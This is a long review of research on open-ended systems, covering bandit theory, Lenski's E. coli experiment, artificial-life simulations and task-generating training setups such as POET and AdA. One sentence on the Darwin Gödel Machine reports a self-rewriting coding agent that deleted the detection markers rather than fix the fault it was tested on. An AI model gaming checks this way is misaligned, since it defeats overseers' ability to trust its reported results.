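An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to $T$. The agent must therefore keep acquiring information at a steady rate, and that information must keep leading to higher rewards. An average that grows more and more slowly, as the logarithm of $T$ does, is not enough.

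### Why familiar bandits fail

An agent cannot use more information than it has collected, so the average bit-equivalent cannot exceed the total information in its history. This rules out several standard bandits with bell-curve (Gaussian) noise as open-ended, because the agent gains information more and more slowly. With a fixed number of unknown quantities, for example, learning each to one more decimal place takes about a hundred times as many trials.

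Other bandits aren't open-ended even though they provide unlimited information. Suppose a bandit has 1,000 arms, each with a fixed, noiseless payout between 0 and 1. One play reveals an arm's payout to infinitely many decimal places, which counts as infinite information. But the agent only has to decide which arm to play, and naming one of 1,000 takes at most $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ nats, so no reward level can require more than that. The same limit, the log of the number of arms, applies to every bandit with finitely many arms, so none of them is open-ended.

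Infinitely many machines do not help if their average rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. All untried machines look alike to the agent, and after $T$ steps it has tried at most $T$ of them. Identifying the best of these takes at most $\log T$ nats of information, which is 13.8 after a million steps and only 27.6 after a trillion. If the average rewards follow a bell curve, the best one found can keep rising without limit, but each further gain takes far longer to find. The best of a million machines is on average about 4.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a trillion about 7.1 better.

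| Bandit | Can information keep arriving at a steady rate? | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of arms, Gaussian noise | No | No |
| Finite number of arms, other or no noise | Yes, in some cases | No |
| Reward depends linearly on a fixed number of unknowns, Gaussian noise | No | No |
| Smooth reward over a bounded range of actions (standard Gaussian process) | No | No |
| Infinitely many arms with independent, identically distributed payouts | Yes, in some cases | No |
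| Insatiable bandit | Yes | Yes |

### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example, the insatiable linear bandit, resembles an endless row of switches. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. The values independently follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. An agent that knows nothing about a switch should leave it off, since turning it on lowers the expected sum by 1, but about 16% of switches have positive values.

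Suppose the agent learns only whether one particular switch is worth turning on. It turns the switch on if the value is positive and otherwise leaves it off. With $\phi$ for the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ for the area to the left of a point, this raises its expected reward by

$$\eta=\phi(1)-\Phi(-1)\approx 0.242-0.159=0.083$$

The answer is yes with probability $p\approx 0.159$, so the information behind the choice is at most

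$$h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)\approx 0.44\ \text{nats}$$

Each additional switch adds the same expected reward and requires the same amount of information. Knowing which of 120 switches to turn on adds about 10 units of expected reward and requires at most about 52 nats. It may be possible to gain 10 units with less information, but Zhu and Van Roy prove that every unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats, so any way of doing so requires at least 20.

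Without noise, a simple agent can test one new switch per step and leave on only those with positive values. After $t$ steps, its expected reward on the next step is about $0.083t-1$, where the 1 is the average loss from testing a new switch. This expected reward reaches zero after about 12 steps and about 82 after 1,000, which requires at least 160 nats of information. The agent's reward per step and the information it needs both grow linearly with time.

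Noise makes this harder, and standard methods fail. Thompson sampling, for instance, has the agent draw a plausible set of values from its current beliefs and act as if they were true. In any such draw, infinitely many untested switches have positive values, so the agent would try to turn on infinitely many, which the rules forbid. Limiting the agent to the first $M$ switches makes its choices legal but caps its average bit-equivalent at $M\log 2$, or 69 nats for 100 switches.

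Zhu and Van Roy solve this by widening the limit gradually. Their agent works in periods, each twice as long as the last, and in each period it considers a number of switches proportional to the period's length. The total reward then grows with the square of time, so the reward per step grows in proportion to time. They also prove that no agent can make the average bit-equivalent grow faster than this in the insatiable bandit.

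### Open-ended does not mean unlimited reward

The bandit with infinitely many machines shows that unlimited rewards and infinitely many actions are not enough for open-endedness. The agent can play only one machine at a time, and learning about one gives it no information about the others. In the insatiable bandit, each good switch adds to the reward from the others, so the agent can use everything it has learned at once.

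An environment can be open-ended even if its rewards are bounded. In a variant called the insatiable logistic bandit, each attempt succeeds with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the sum of the values of the switches that are on. The reward never exceeds 1, but Zhu and Van Roy prove that an average success rate of $\rho$ requires at least $2\log\frac{1}{1-\rho}-2\log 2$ nats of information, which grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1.

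| Average success rate | Information needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 nats |
| 99% | 7.8 nats |
| 99.9% | 12.4 nats |
| 99.99% | 17.0 nats |

Each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds 4.6 nats to this minimum. Without noise, the agent that tests one new switch per step cuts the upper limit on its failure rate tenfold about every 39 steps, so the information it uses grows steadily and the environment is open-ended.

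The agent is also close to saturation, because improving from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to its score. An open-ended environment can have almost no headroom left. How much the remaining gain matters depends on the stakes. Fewer failures matter a lot to an airline with millions of flights a year, but very little to someone playing an arcade game. Zhu and Van Roy's definition measures how long there is something useful to learn, but not how much that learning is worth.

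Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge two other limits. Their definition applies only to bandits, in which an action earns a reward but, unlike in chess, business or research, does not change the situation the agent faces next. Their successful agent also needs someone to set its learning schedule in advance, which they warn may make it fragile in practice.

The bit-equivalent also counts only information and ignores the effort of working things out. Someone who knows the rules of chess has all the information that perfect play requires, so extending the definition to games would give perfect chess a bit-equivalent of zero. The same holds for proving a theorem from known axioms. The bit-equivalent therefore leaves out the headroom that comes from hard computation. The definition from Hughes and colleagues can capture this headroom because its observer may be unable to work out what comes next.

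### Whether anyone can measure it

If open-endedness depends on the observer, two people can watch the same system and disagree about whether it is open-ended without either being wrong. Stanley and colleagues suspect that some subjectivity is unavoidable. Bicycle gears, for example, are an innovation only to people who live in a world with hills and want to climb them.

Hughes and colleagues reply that the question becomes objective once someone specifies the observer. To find out whether a system is open-ended for humans, researchers can test how well people predict its output. They could also ask language models to judge its novelty, or train a program to make the predictions. Hughes and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if "reasonable" means approaching Solomonoff induction. This idealised method of prediction weighs every computable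 explanation and favours shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, so the suggestion gives a reason to hope for agreement but no practical test.

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham object to quantifying open-endedness. Any measure relies on a model of what the system can do, and they argue that an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, where the measure no longer applies. For example, a biologist who measured only the shapes of single cells would have had no way to score the first many-celled body. An earlier paper, *Open-Endedness* (2016), uses "variation" for novelty that stays within the model, such as a new value for a variable it already contains, like the leg length of a known animal.

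Stepney and Hickinbotham tested several measures of open-endedness on long runs of Stringmol, a simulation in which strings of symbols react with one another like molecules. Parasites appeared, and the other strings evolved ways to counter them. Channon and colleagues report that the analysis began with general measures but then needed measures designed for particular innovations in Stringmol. Stepney and Hickinbotham expect the same need wherever open-endedness is involved, and would rather study the mechanisms that produce open-endedness.

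Some researchers still pursue general tests. Channon combined five methods into one procedure that tracks useful novelty, accumulated success, diversity and complexity, and classifies a system by the trends in these measures. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a study of a simulated world of lifelike patterns, acknowledges that researchers still dispute the definition of open-endedness and calls for robust measures, but builds more inventive systems in the meantime. Stanley and colleagues likewise note that AI has advanced without an agreed measure of intelligence.

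Hughes and colleagues' definition partly answers the objection, because its observer keeps updating her model as new artifacts arrive. When a system goes beyond her current model, her prediction error rises, and that counts as novelty. But she has to fix in advance which errors count, so she would miss an innovation in a feature she ignores.

Zhu and Van Roy avoid the problem by reasoning from an exact description of the environment, without watching it run. Nobody has such a description of evolution or the economy, so researchers have to judge them from their history so far. No finite record can settle whether novelty lasts forever, since something more surprising may still follow a long dull stretch.

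## Evolution in living and simulated populations

Biologists usually attribute unending adaptation to changing surroundings, including rival species that adapt in turn. A population in a constant environment should therefore eventually stop improving. Richard Lenski's experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has tested this since 1988 by keeping the bacteria's environment constant.

### Twelve populations in a constant world

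Lenski founded twelve populations of bacteria from a single ancestral strain. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the routine. Every day a researcher moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh liquid at the same temperature, with the same small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples. The frozen bacteria survive, so a population can later compete against its own ancestors.

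Fitness in this experiment is the result of such a contest. Researchers mix evolved and ancestral bacteria in equal amounts, let them grow together, and count both types before and after. A harmless genetic marker makes one type form red colonies and the other white ones. Fitness $w$ is the evolved type's growth divided by the ancestor's:

$$w=\frac{\log(\text{evolved cells after}/\text{before})}{\log(\text{ancestral cells after}/\text{before})}$$

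If the ancestor doubles 5 times in a day and the evolved type doubles 7.5 times, $w$ is 1.5, and the evolved cells end the day outnumbering the ancestral ones by 5.7 to 1.

This measures how well a population does against a rival, which is different from how well it does alone. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows in its own flask. Contests against a fixed rival could also mislead if A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, as can happen in Go. Lenski and a colleague looked for this pattern in hundreds of contests among samples from one population and found no significant sign of it.

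### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

According to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, an evolutionary biologist of the late 1990s might have expected the bacteria to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. They did improve quickly at first and then much more slowly. In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, with $t$ as the number of generations:

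$$\text{hyperbola: } w=1+\frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431}\qquad\text{power law: } w=(0.00515\,t+1)^{0.0950}$$

The hyperbola can never exceed 1.7007. The power law also slows down, but it has no upper limit.

| Generations | Time at 6.6 a day | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 60,000 | 25 years | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 million | about 410 years | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | about 410,000 years | 1.70 | 4.34 |

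Under the power law, fitness growth becomes extremely slow. The first 10,000 generations raise fitness by 46%, the sixth 10,000 by 1.7%, and the 10,000 after the millionth generation by less than 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about $10^{0.095}=1.24$, so doubling fitness takes about $2^{1/0.095}$, or 1,475, times as many generations. A population at generation 60,000 would need another 89 million generations, or about 37,000 years, to double its fitness.

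Both curves fitted the data well, but the power law fitted better. As a stricter test, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted both curves to early stretches, such as the first 20,000 generations, and compared their forecasts with the later data. The hyperbola consistently forecast too little improvement, while the power law was accurate.

They also proposed a mechanism that combines two effects. First, several helpful mutations often arise at about the same time in different cells, and because the bacteria do not mix their genes by mating, these lineages compete and most of the mutations are lost. Second, a given mutation tends to help a fit bacterium less than an unfit one. A mathematical model with these two effects produces a power law, and it correctly predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster.

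### What later measurements found

In 2015, Lenski and colleagues tested the old curves on new data from more than 1,100 contests with bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They expected tiny changes, so they competed the bacteria against a strain from generation 40,000 instead of the ancestor. This strain was a closer match, which allowed contests to last three days. They left out three populations that the standard test could no longer measure.

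| Gain in fitness | Hyperbola's forecast | Power law's forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

All nine populations improved in both periods. The power law somewhat underestimated the gains, and its error over the whole period was barely statistically significant. The hyperbola's forecast was far worse. Even from its own estimate for generation 40,000, a 5.1% gain takes average fitness to 1.71, just above the limit the hyperbola predicts.

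The least fit of the nine populations should have had the most room to improve, but it gained the least. Lenski and colleagues suspect that some of its early mutations, though useful at the time, left it with fewer improvements within reach. A population can therefore slow down because of its own history, even when others have reached higher fitness in an identical environment.

Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the 2013 data and found a narrower lead for the power law, which explains 70.1% of the variation in fitness, compared with 68.2% for the hyperbola. The original figures were much higher because Wiser and his coauthors compared their curves with averages across the populations, which hide most of the scatter. Fink and Manhart also fitted a slightly different power law, in which the gain over the ancestor after $t$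 generations is $(0.000007\,t)^{0.30}$. It also has no limit, but at generation one million it gives a fitness of about 2.8, compared with 2.25 for the original.

They also showed that whether fitness appears to have a ceiling can depend on how it is defined. Suppose a population's growth rate stops increasing, but it needs more and more glucose per cell. When it shares a flask with its ancestor, it then uses up the glucose sooner, so the ancestor doubles fewer times. The difference between the two types' growth can level off while their ratio, $w$, keeps rising. In the real data both measures kept rising, and the power law fitted both better.

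Shorter experiments cannot distinguish between the curves. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* compared several models on yeast that had evolved for about 500 generations. The power law was the most probable, but a model that saturates was almost as probable, and the data did not rule out any of the models.

The *E. coli* experiment is strong evidence that a fixed world can keep yielding gains for tens of thousands of generations, and that any ceiling is higher than the hyperbola implied. Like any finite record, it cannot rule out a ceiling, because a curve that followed the power law for a million generations and then went flat would fit the measurements so far equally well. Physics presumably limits how fast a cell can grow, but Wiser and his coauthors calculated that even after millions of generations, the growth rates predicted by the power law would stay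 within the range known from other bacteria.

### The bacteria that learned to use citrate

The liquid in the flasks has always contained citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food in these conditions. One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on it. The environment had not changed, but this population now had a second source of food that the other eleven could not use.

Neither curve could have predicted citrate use, because both describe gradual improvement at living on glucose. Citrate use also made fitness hard to measure, since its advantage depends strongly on how many cells of each type are present, so Lenski and colleagues had to leave this population out. A world with fixed contents can still have headroom that its inhabitants cannot yet reach, and counting only the resources in the flask that the ancestor could eat would have set the ceiling too low.

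### Tierra, Avida and Chromaria

Simulated worlds let researchers run evolution under rules they know completely. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Mutations alter the programs, and some evolved into parasites that used other programs' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Ray had not written any parasites, but they were still competing to copy themselves, like the other organisms.

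Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown introduced, adds tasks by giving programs extra processing time for performing logical operations on numbers. Lenski, Ofria, Adami and Robert Pennock used it in 2003 to study how complex abilities evolve. Populations could evolve the hardest operation when simpler ones were also rewarded, by building on parts that had first served other purposes, but populations rewarded only for the hardest operation did not evolve it. The list of rewarded operations was fixed, so a population that performed them all could only find more efficient ways to perform them.

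Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley tried to remove that limit with Chromaria, a world built around their four conditions for open-endedness. Each creature is a pattern of colours and has to find a spot that suits them before it can reproduce. It then becomes part of the landscape and gives later creatures new places to settle. The opportunities grow with the population, but they are all patches of colour to match.

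### Counting what survives

Mark Bedau's activity statistics are an attempt to measure whether a world keeps producing useful novelty. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, apply them in these steps:

1. Choose what to count, such as genotypes (distinct sets of genes) or families of species.
2. Give each one a counter that goes up by one for every time step it exists. The idea is that useful innovations last.
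3. Count how many kinds exist at a given moment. This is the diversity, $D$.
4. Add up the counters of all existing kinds and divide by $D$ to get the mean activity.
5. Add up only the counters that have recently become high enough to suggest usefulness, and divide by $D$ to get the new activity.

If three genotypes have existed for 5, 3 and 1 steps, the diversity is 3, the total activity is 9 and the mean activity is 3. If a genotype counts as a new success when its counter is from 3 to 4, only the second qualifies, and the new activity is its counter divided by the diversity, 3 ÷ 3 = 1.

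A useless genotype can also last a long time by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Activity that also appears in the shadow is not evidence of adaptation. In one run, ages above about 210,000 steps were more common in the real simulation than in its shadow, so they looked for new successes around that age.

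| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptation | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2. Bounded adaptation | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3. Unbounded adaptation | unbounded | positive | bounded |

Total activity is diversity times mean activity, so in class 3 it grows without limit because the number of kinds keeps growing. A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if it keeps growing at least in proportion to time, so even the power law for *E. coli* fitness would count as bounded.

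Bedau and colleagues tested Echo, a simulation by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters they carry. They varied the mutation rate, the frequency of interactions and the amount of resources agents needed to stay alive, across the whole range in which agents could survive. With mutation rates near zero or near the maximum, Echo behaved like its shadow and fell into class 1. It reached class 2 with moderate mutation, frequent interaction and substantial resource needs, but no setting brought it to class 3.

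Bedau and colleagues studied two fossil data sets, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one of 3,358 families of sea animals. In both, diversity rose over more than 500 million years despite mass extinctions, and new families kept appearing.

The comparison has weaknesses. More fossils are available from recent periods than from older ones, which, as Bedau and colleagues acknowledge, would make diversity seem to rise even if it had not. They also had no neutral shadow for the fossils and assumed that any family that left a trace was well adapted. And they compared a whole planet with simulated worlds that each had a single site. They guessed that bacteria in a laboratory vessel might also be bounded, for lack of space and time. The *E. coli* results do not refute this guess, because fitness can keep rising while the number of kinds in a flask stays limited.

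### Why simulated worlds level off

A finite system with fixed rules and no randomness must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat what followed. For example, a row of 7 cells that are each on or off has $2^7=128$ states, so it must repeat within 128 steps. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2017) uses this limit to define open-endedness. It calls one part of a larger system open-ended if its history runs past the limit without repeating and no isolated row with a fixed rule could have produced that history.

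In their simulations, each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are $2^8=256$ rules. Adams and colleagues let the rule of one row, the "organism", change over time in three ways:

- **By its own state and its surroundings.** The organism compares how often each three-cell pattern occurs in itself and in a second row, the "environment". It reverses the outcome for any pattern that is at least as common in itself.
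- **By its surroundings alone.** The environment's eight cells spell out the organism's next rule.
- **By chance.** Each outcome in the rule may flip at random at every step.

| Share of runs that were open-ended | 3 cells | 5 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own state and equal-sized surroundings | 0.02% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Own state and surroundings 2.5 times as large | 28% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Surroundings alone | 42% | 10% | 0.7% |
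| Chance | 7.4% | 2.8% | 0.0005% |

Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs at 8 cells when the environment alone or chance set the rule. They conclude that, of the three mechanisms, only rules that depend on a system's own state scale, and they note that genes and their proteins also regulate each other. The evidence is modest because the rows were tiny and the share in the second line also fell as the organism grew. The environment also supplies much of the novelty. An organism of 4 cells with an environment of 10 has at most $2^4\times2^8\times2^{10}$, or about 4 million, combinations of states and rule, so the pair must repeat eventually. Even a history that never repeats may contain nothing useful.

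Repetition is also unlikely to stop larger simulations, because a row of 300 cells has about $10^{90}$ states, far more than any computer could visit. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* offers a better explanation. Each innovation enlarges the space of possibilities, but exploring the new space is only variation, so the system needs further innovations to keep going. On this view, Avida's programs vary within a space largely fixed by the list of rewarded operations, and Chromaria's creatures keep adding places to settle without adding new ways to live.

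The number of possible forms may account for much of the rest. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* calls life on Earth "effectively open-ended", because a finite biosphere has so many possible forms that it shows no clear sign of exhausting them. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, possible sequences. But a large space is not enough, since Tierra's programs also have more possible forms than any run could try. The possible forms must also include new ways to survive and reproduce, such as feeding on citrate, which one population in Lenski's flasks evolved to do.

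## Training environments that invent new tasks

In Tierra, Avida and Chromaria, the kinds of challenge that creatures could meet were decided in advance. Other researchers have built training systems that invent new tasks for an agent as it improves, so that it always has something left to learn. Some of these systems have run long enough for researchers to see what eventually stops them.

### POET's obstacle courses

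Wang, Lehman and colleagues' *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) trains a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses that the program invents. Kenneth Stanley, who helped devise novelty search and Chromaria, also worked on the system at Uber. A small neural network controls the walker's hips and knees, and ten rangefinders measure the ground ahead. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

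A short list of numbers describes each course. The numbers set the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats four steps:

1. **Mutate.** Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and change some of its numbers slightly.
2. **Filter.** Each new course gets a copy of the old course's walker. POET discards the course if this walker scores below 50, which suggests that the course is too hard, or above 300, which suggests that it is too easy. It gives priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones.
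3. **Train.** POET tries 512 slightly different versions of each walker's network and shifts the network towards the versions that scored best.
4. **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tests walkers from other courses on each course. If one of them beats the resident walker, a copy takes over.

POET keeps up to 20 courses active and retires the oldest to make room for new ones. Its filter for new courses is a version of the minimal criterion that Soros and Stanley proposed as a condition for open-endedness.

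Transfer helps because a walker can get stuck in a poor habit that works well enough on its own course. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its descendant on a course with small stumps had to stand up to get over them. POET later moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. With the same amount of training, the crouching walker never learned to stand and reached only 309. In each run, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker succeeded.

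### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues chose five courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers from scratch on each one. They used POET's training method and made five attempts at each course.

| Main obstacle | Best score in five attempts (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large steps | 24.0 |
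| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

The new walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first dangerous obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. POET's walkers had already crossed these courses, so the plateau came from the training route and not from the task. Without that comparison, the new walkers' low scores could have been mistaken for a limit of the walker's body.

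An ordinary curriculum of gradually harder courses did not close the gap either. The researchers started walkers on flat ground and increased the obstacles step by step towards one of POET's courses, using as much training as POET had used on it. These walkers often solved the easiest courses but fell well short on the harder ones. The most difficult category had stumps at least 1.2 times as high, gaps at least twice as wide, and ground at least 4.5 times as rough as in a standard benchmark for such walkers. POET solved courses in this category, but solved none when the researchers switched off transfer.

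These comparisons somewhat favour POET because it chose the courses. Another method might solve courses that POET would never reach. But the results are good evidence that an agent can need skills from tasks that look unrelated to its goal, and that nobody could easily have listed those tasks beforehand.

### A count of new courses

In POET, each kind of obstacle had a maximum size, and the walker's body never changed, so some gaps would always be too wide to jump. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) loosened the limit on obstacles by using a second neural network to generate the terrain. This network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. It starts simple and grows as mutations add parts, and in principle it can produce any landscape in any amount of detail.

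POET now needed a new measure of novelty, since the old one compared the numbers that described each course. Enhanced POET compares how the walkers rank on each course. A walker that keeps one leg raised comes last on flat ground, where it wastes energy, but may come first among high stumps. If the walkers rank in an unusual order on a new course, it probably poses a new kind of challenge. On the original courses, this measure needed about 82% more computation than the hand-made one to produce the same variety, but it can work for almost any kind of task.

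The researchers also proposed a progress measure called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers produced so far in the run, and if some walker later solves it. Impossible courses therefore add nothing, and neither do courses that an existing walker finds easy.

The original POET's count flattened after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when its runs ended at 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. A run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. When the researchers separately tried two of the changes, the new novelty measure and a more efficient transfer test, on the old courses, each produced only the same range of difficulty as before. The richer way of describing the ground therefore probably accounts for most of the extra growth.

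Wang and colleagues attribute the slight slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to solve before POET can create more. They still expect the count to flatten once no new ground remains that the walker could physically cross. They argue that this limit comes from using a world made of obstacle courses, and that the method may have no limit of its own.

The count also gives every solved course the same weight, however useful the skill it teaches. The walkers tended to specialise in particular courses, so the count can rise as specialists are added, even if no single agent becomes more capable.

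### XLand and AdA

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind tried to train one agent that could handle a whole space of tasks. They built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and the other players' behaviour. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player earns reward for seeing the other, who earns reward for staying out of sight.

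A landscape of 9 by 9 tiles has more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts, and there are more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games with up to three alternative ways to earn reward. Training on a fixed mix of these tasks did not work well, so the researchers kept adjusting the mix based on the agents' performance. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve, including versions of capture the flag that were not in its training tasks.

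Earning some reward is a low bar, and nobody knew the best possible score on most of the tasks, so Stooke and colleagues compared each agent with a mixture of the best agents trained so far. When a better agent appeared, it raised the standard for all the others. A score of 100% on this scale means matching the best known play, so the true headroom remains unknown.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to work out the rules of each task for itself. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an extended XLand with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. In this version, certain objects vanish when they touch or come close to each other, and others appear in their place. The game can hide these rules, so the player has to discover them by experimenting. AdA gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task and remembers earlier attempts while its network stays unchanged.

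Most random tasks would teach AdA little because they are too easy or too hard. The researchers tried two ways of choosing better ones:

- **Comparison with doing nothing.** The system tries AdA on a task, also tries a player that never moves, and uses the task for training only if the two sets of scores meet certain conditions.
- **Estimated regret.** Regret is the gap between what AdA earns on a task and the most it could earn. The system keeps a collection of the tasks with the highest regret, trains on them repeatedly, and replaces the lowest-ranked task whenever it finds a better one.

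Regret on a single task is equal to headroom. Calculating it requires knowing the best possible score, so the system estimates it instead, for example from the errors in AdA's predictions. Both methods did far better than random selection, and regret did better than comparing AdA with a policy that does nothing, especially when AdA had many attempts at a task. The chosen tasks also became more complex over time, although neither method explicitly selects for complexity.

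AdA improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 test tasks outside the training set. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores rose with practice about as quickly as those of human players. Some of these players complained of a lag in the controls, so the comparison is better evidence about speed of learning than about level of skill. People could also solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which very rarely happens in XLand.

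### Why AdA levelled off

Hughes and colleagues, who judged AdA to be open-ended for only about a month of training, attribute the levelling off to its limited task space and network size. AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks, less than one part in $10^{29}$ of the possible total, so it cannot have run out of tasks. More plausibly, most of the remaining tasks resembled ones it had already trained on, since they all use the same small set of shapes, colours and relations.

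Other experiments with AdA support both explanations. When the researchers increased the training pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion, scores on unseen tasks rose, and the larger of two networks gained more than the smaller. When they made the tasks simpler but kept the pool the same size, enlarging the network helped less. A larger network therefore helped more when the training tasks were more numerous or more complex.

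Network size had a regular effect. With $y$ for the score and $N$ for the size of the network, the results roughly followed

$$1-y=cN^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in size would therefore remove about the same share of the remaining gap. The formula never lets the score exceed 1, but 1 is not the skill ceiling. It is the score of AdA itself after extra training on the test tasks. The networks also ranged only from 6 million to 265 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and none had quite finished improving. The experiments show that both factors mattered, but they do not show how much longer than a month either change would have kept AdA learning.

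### Language models as inventors and judges

POET and XLand can only produce tasks that fit a description written by their designers. In 2024 Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented OMNI-EPIC, which replaces that description with computer code. A language model proposes a new task in words, based on a record of earlier tasks, including failures. A language model then writes the program for it, including the simulated world and a test of success. A separate check compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it does not seem interestingly new. If the task passes, the system trains a simulated robot on it and records the result.

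Code can describe any world that a computer can simulate, so the task description is no longer the tightest limit. The researchers added a condition to ANNECS, so that a task counts only if the language model also finds it interesting. The full system scored higher on this count than versions without the record of earlier tasks or without the judge of interest. But the longest demonstration assumed that robots would learn each task, because training them would have taken a lot of computation, so it mainly tested whether the system could keep inventing tasks, rather than whether robots could keep learning them.

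Using a language model as the judge creates a new limit. The model learns what people find interesting from what they have already written, so it may reject a stepping stone whose value nobody has noticed yet. POET's crouching walker improved because of a course with stumps, which had no obvious connection to walking on flat ground. A stricter judge might also have rejected some of the courses that led to POET's hardest ones, while a looser judge would accept endless variations on old tasks. The number of tasks added cannot reveal either error, because the same kind of model determines which tasks are counted.

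The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and others presented in 2025, changes the agent and leaves the tasks fixed. The agent is a coding program that rewrites its own code. The system picks a version from a growing archive, has it propose and make an improvement to itself, and tests the result on a set of programming problems. Versions that still work join the archive, including some that score worse than their parents. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

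As in POET, keeping weaker versions helped. A variant that always built on the latest version did worse, and some of the best versions descended from mediocre ones. The search is open-ended in the sense that it keeps many lines of development going, but the task world is closed because no program can solve more than 100% of a fixed set of problems. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came only from better tools and better ways of using the model. In a separate experiment meant to stop the program from making up tool results, one version scored well without fixing the fault, by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect it.

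### Generated worlds and populations of agents

Some newer systems do without a hand-built simulator. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, learned from video how scenes change. It generates a world from a written description, frame by frame, as a person or a program moves through it. The company has published measurements of the worlds but not of the skills of agents trained in them. Genie 3 runs at 24 frames a second and allows only a limited range of actions. It keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes, so it would not suit a task that takes an hour of exploration to learn.

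Generated worlds also have no built-in score. In SIMA 2, an agent that DeepMind presented in November 2025, a language model proposes tasks and estimates how well the agent did, and the agent learns from those estimates. The language model's limits therefore affect training in two ways, because it has to choose worthwhile tasks and recognise success without fixed rules for it.

*TerraLingua* (2026) gives a population of language-model agents no task beyond staying alive. The agents live on a grid, where they need energy, have limited lifespans and can reproduce. They can also write any rule, plan or record that words can express, and these texts stay in the world after their authors die, so later agents can read and build on them. The paper objects that POET, although it invents new courses, still pursues a goal set in advance, which is to complete each course.

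A separate language model, which the researchers call the AI Anthropologist, reads the logs without intervening. It found cooperative norms, divided labour, attempts at government and branching families of texts that built on earlier ones. Runs that began similarly ended differently, and the researchers traced some of the differences to particular innovations. The results support the idea that lasting texts help a population accumulate knowledge.

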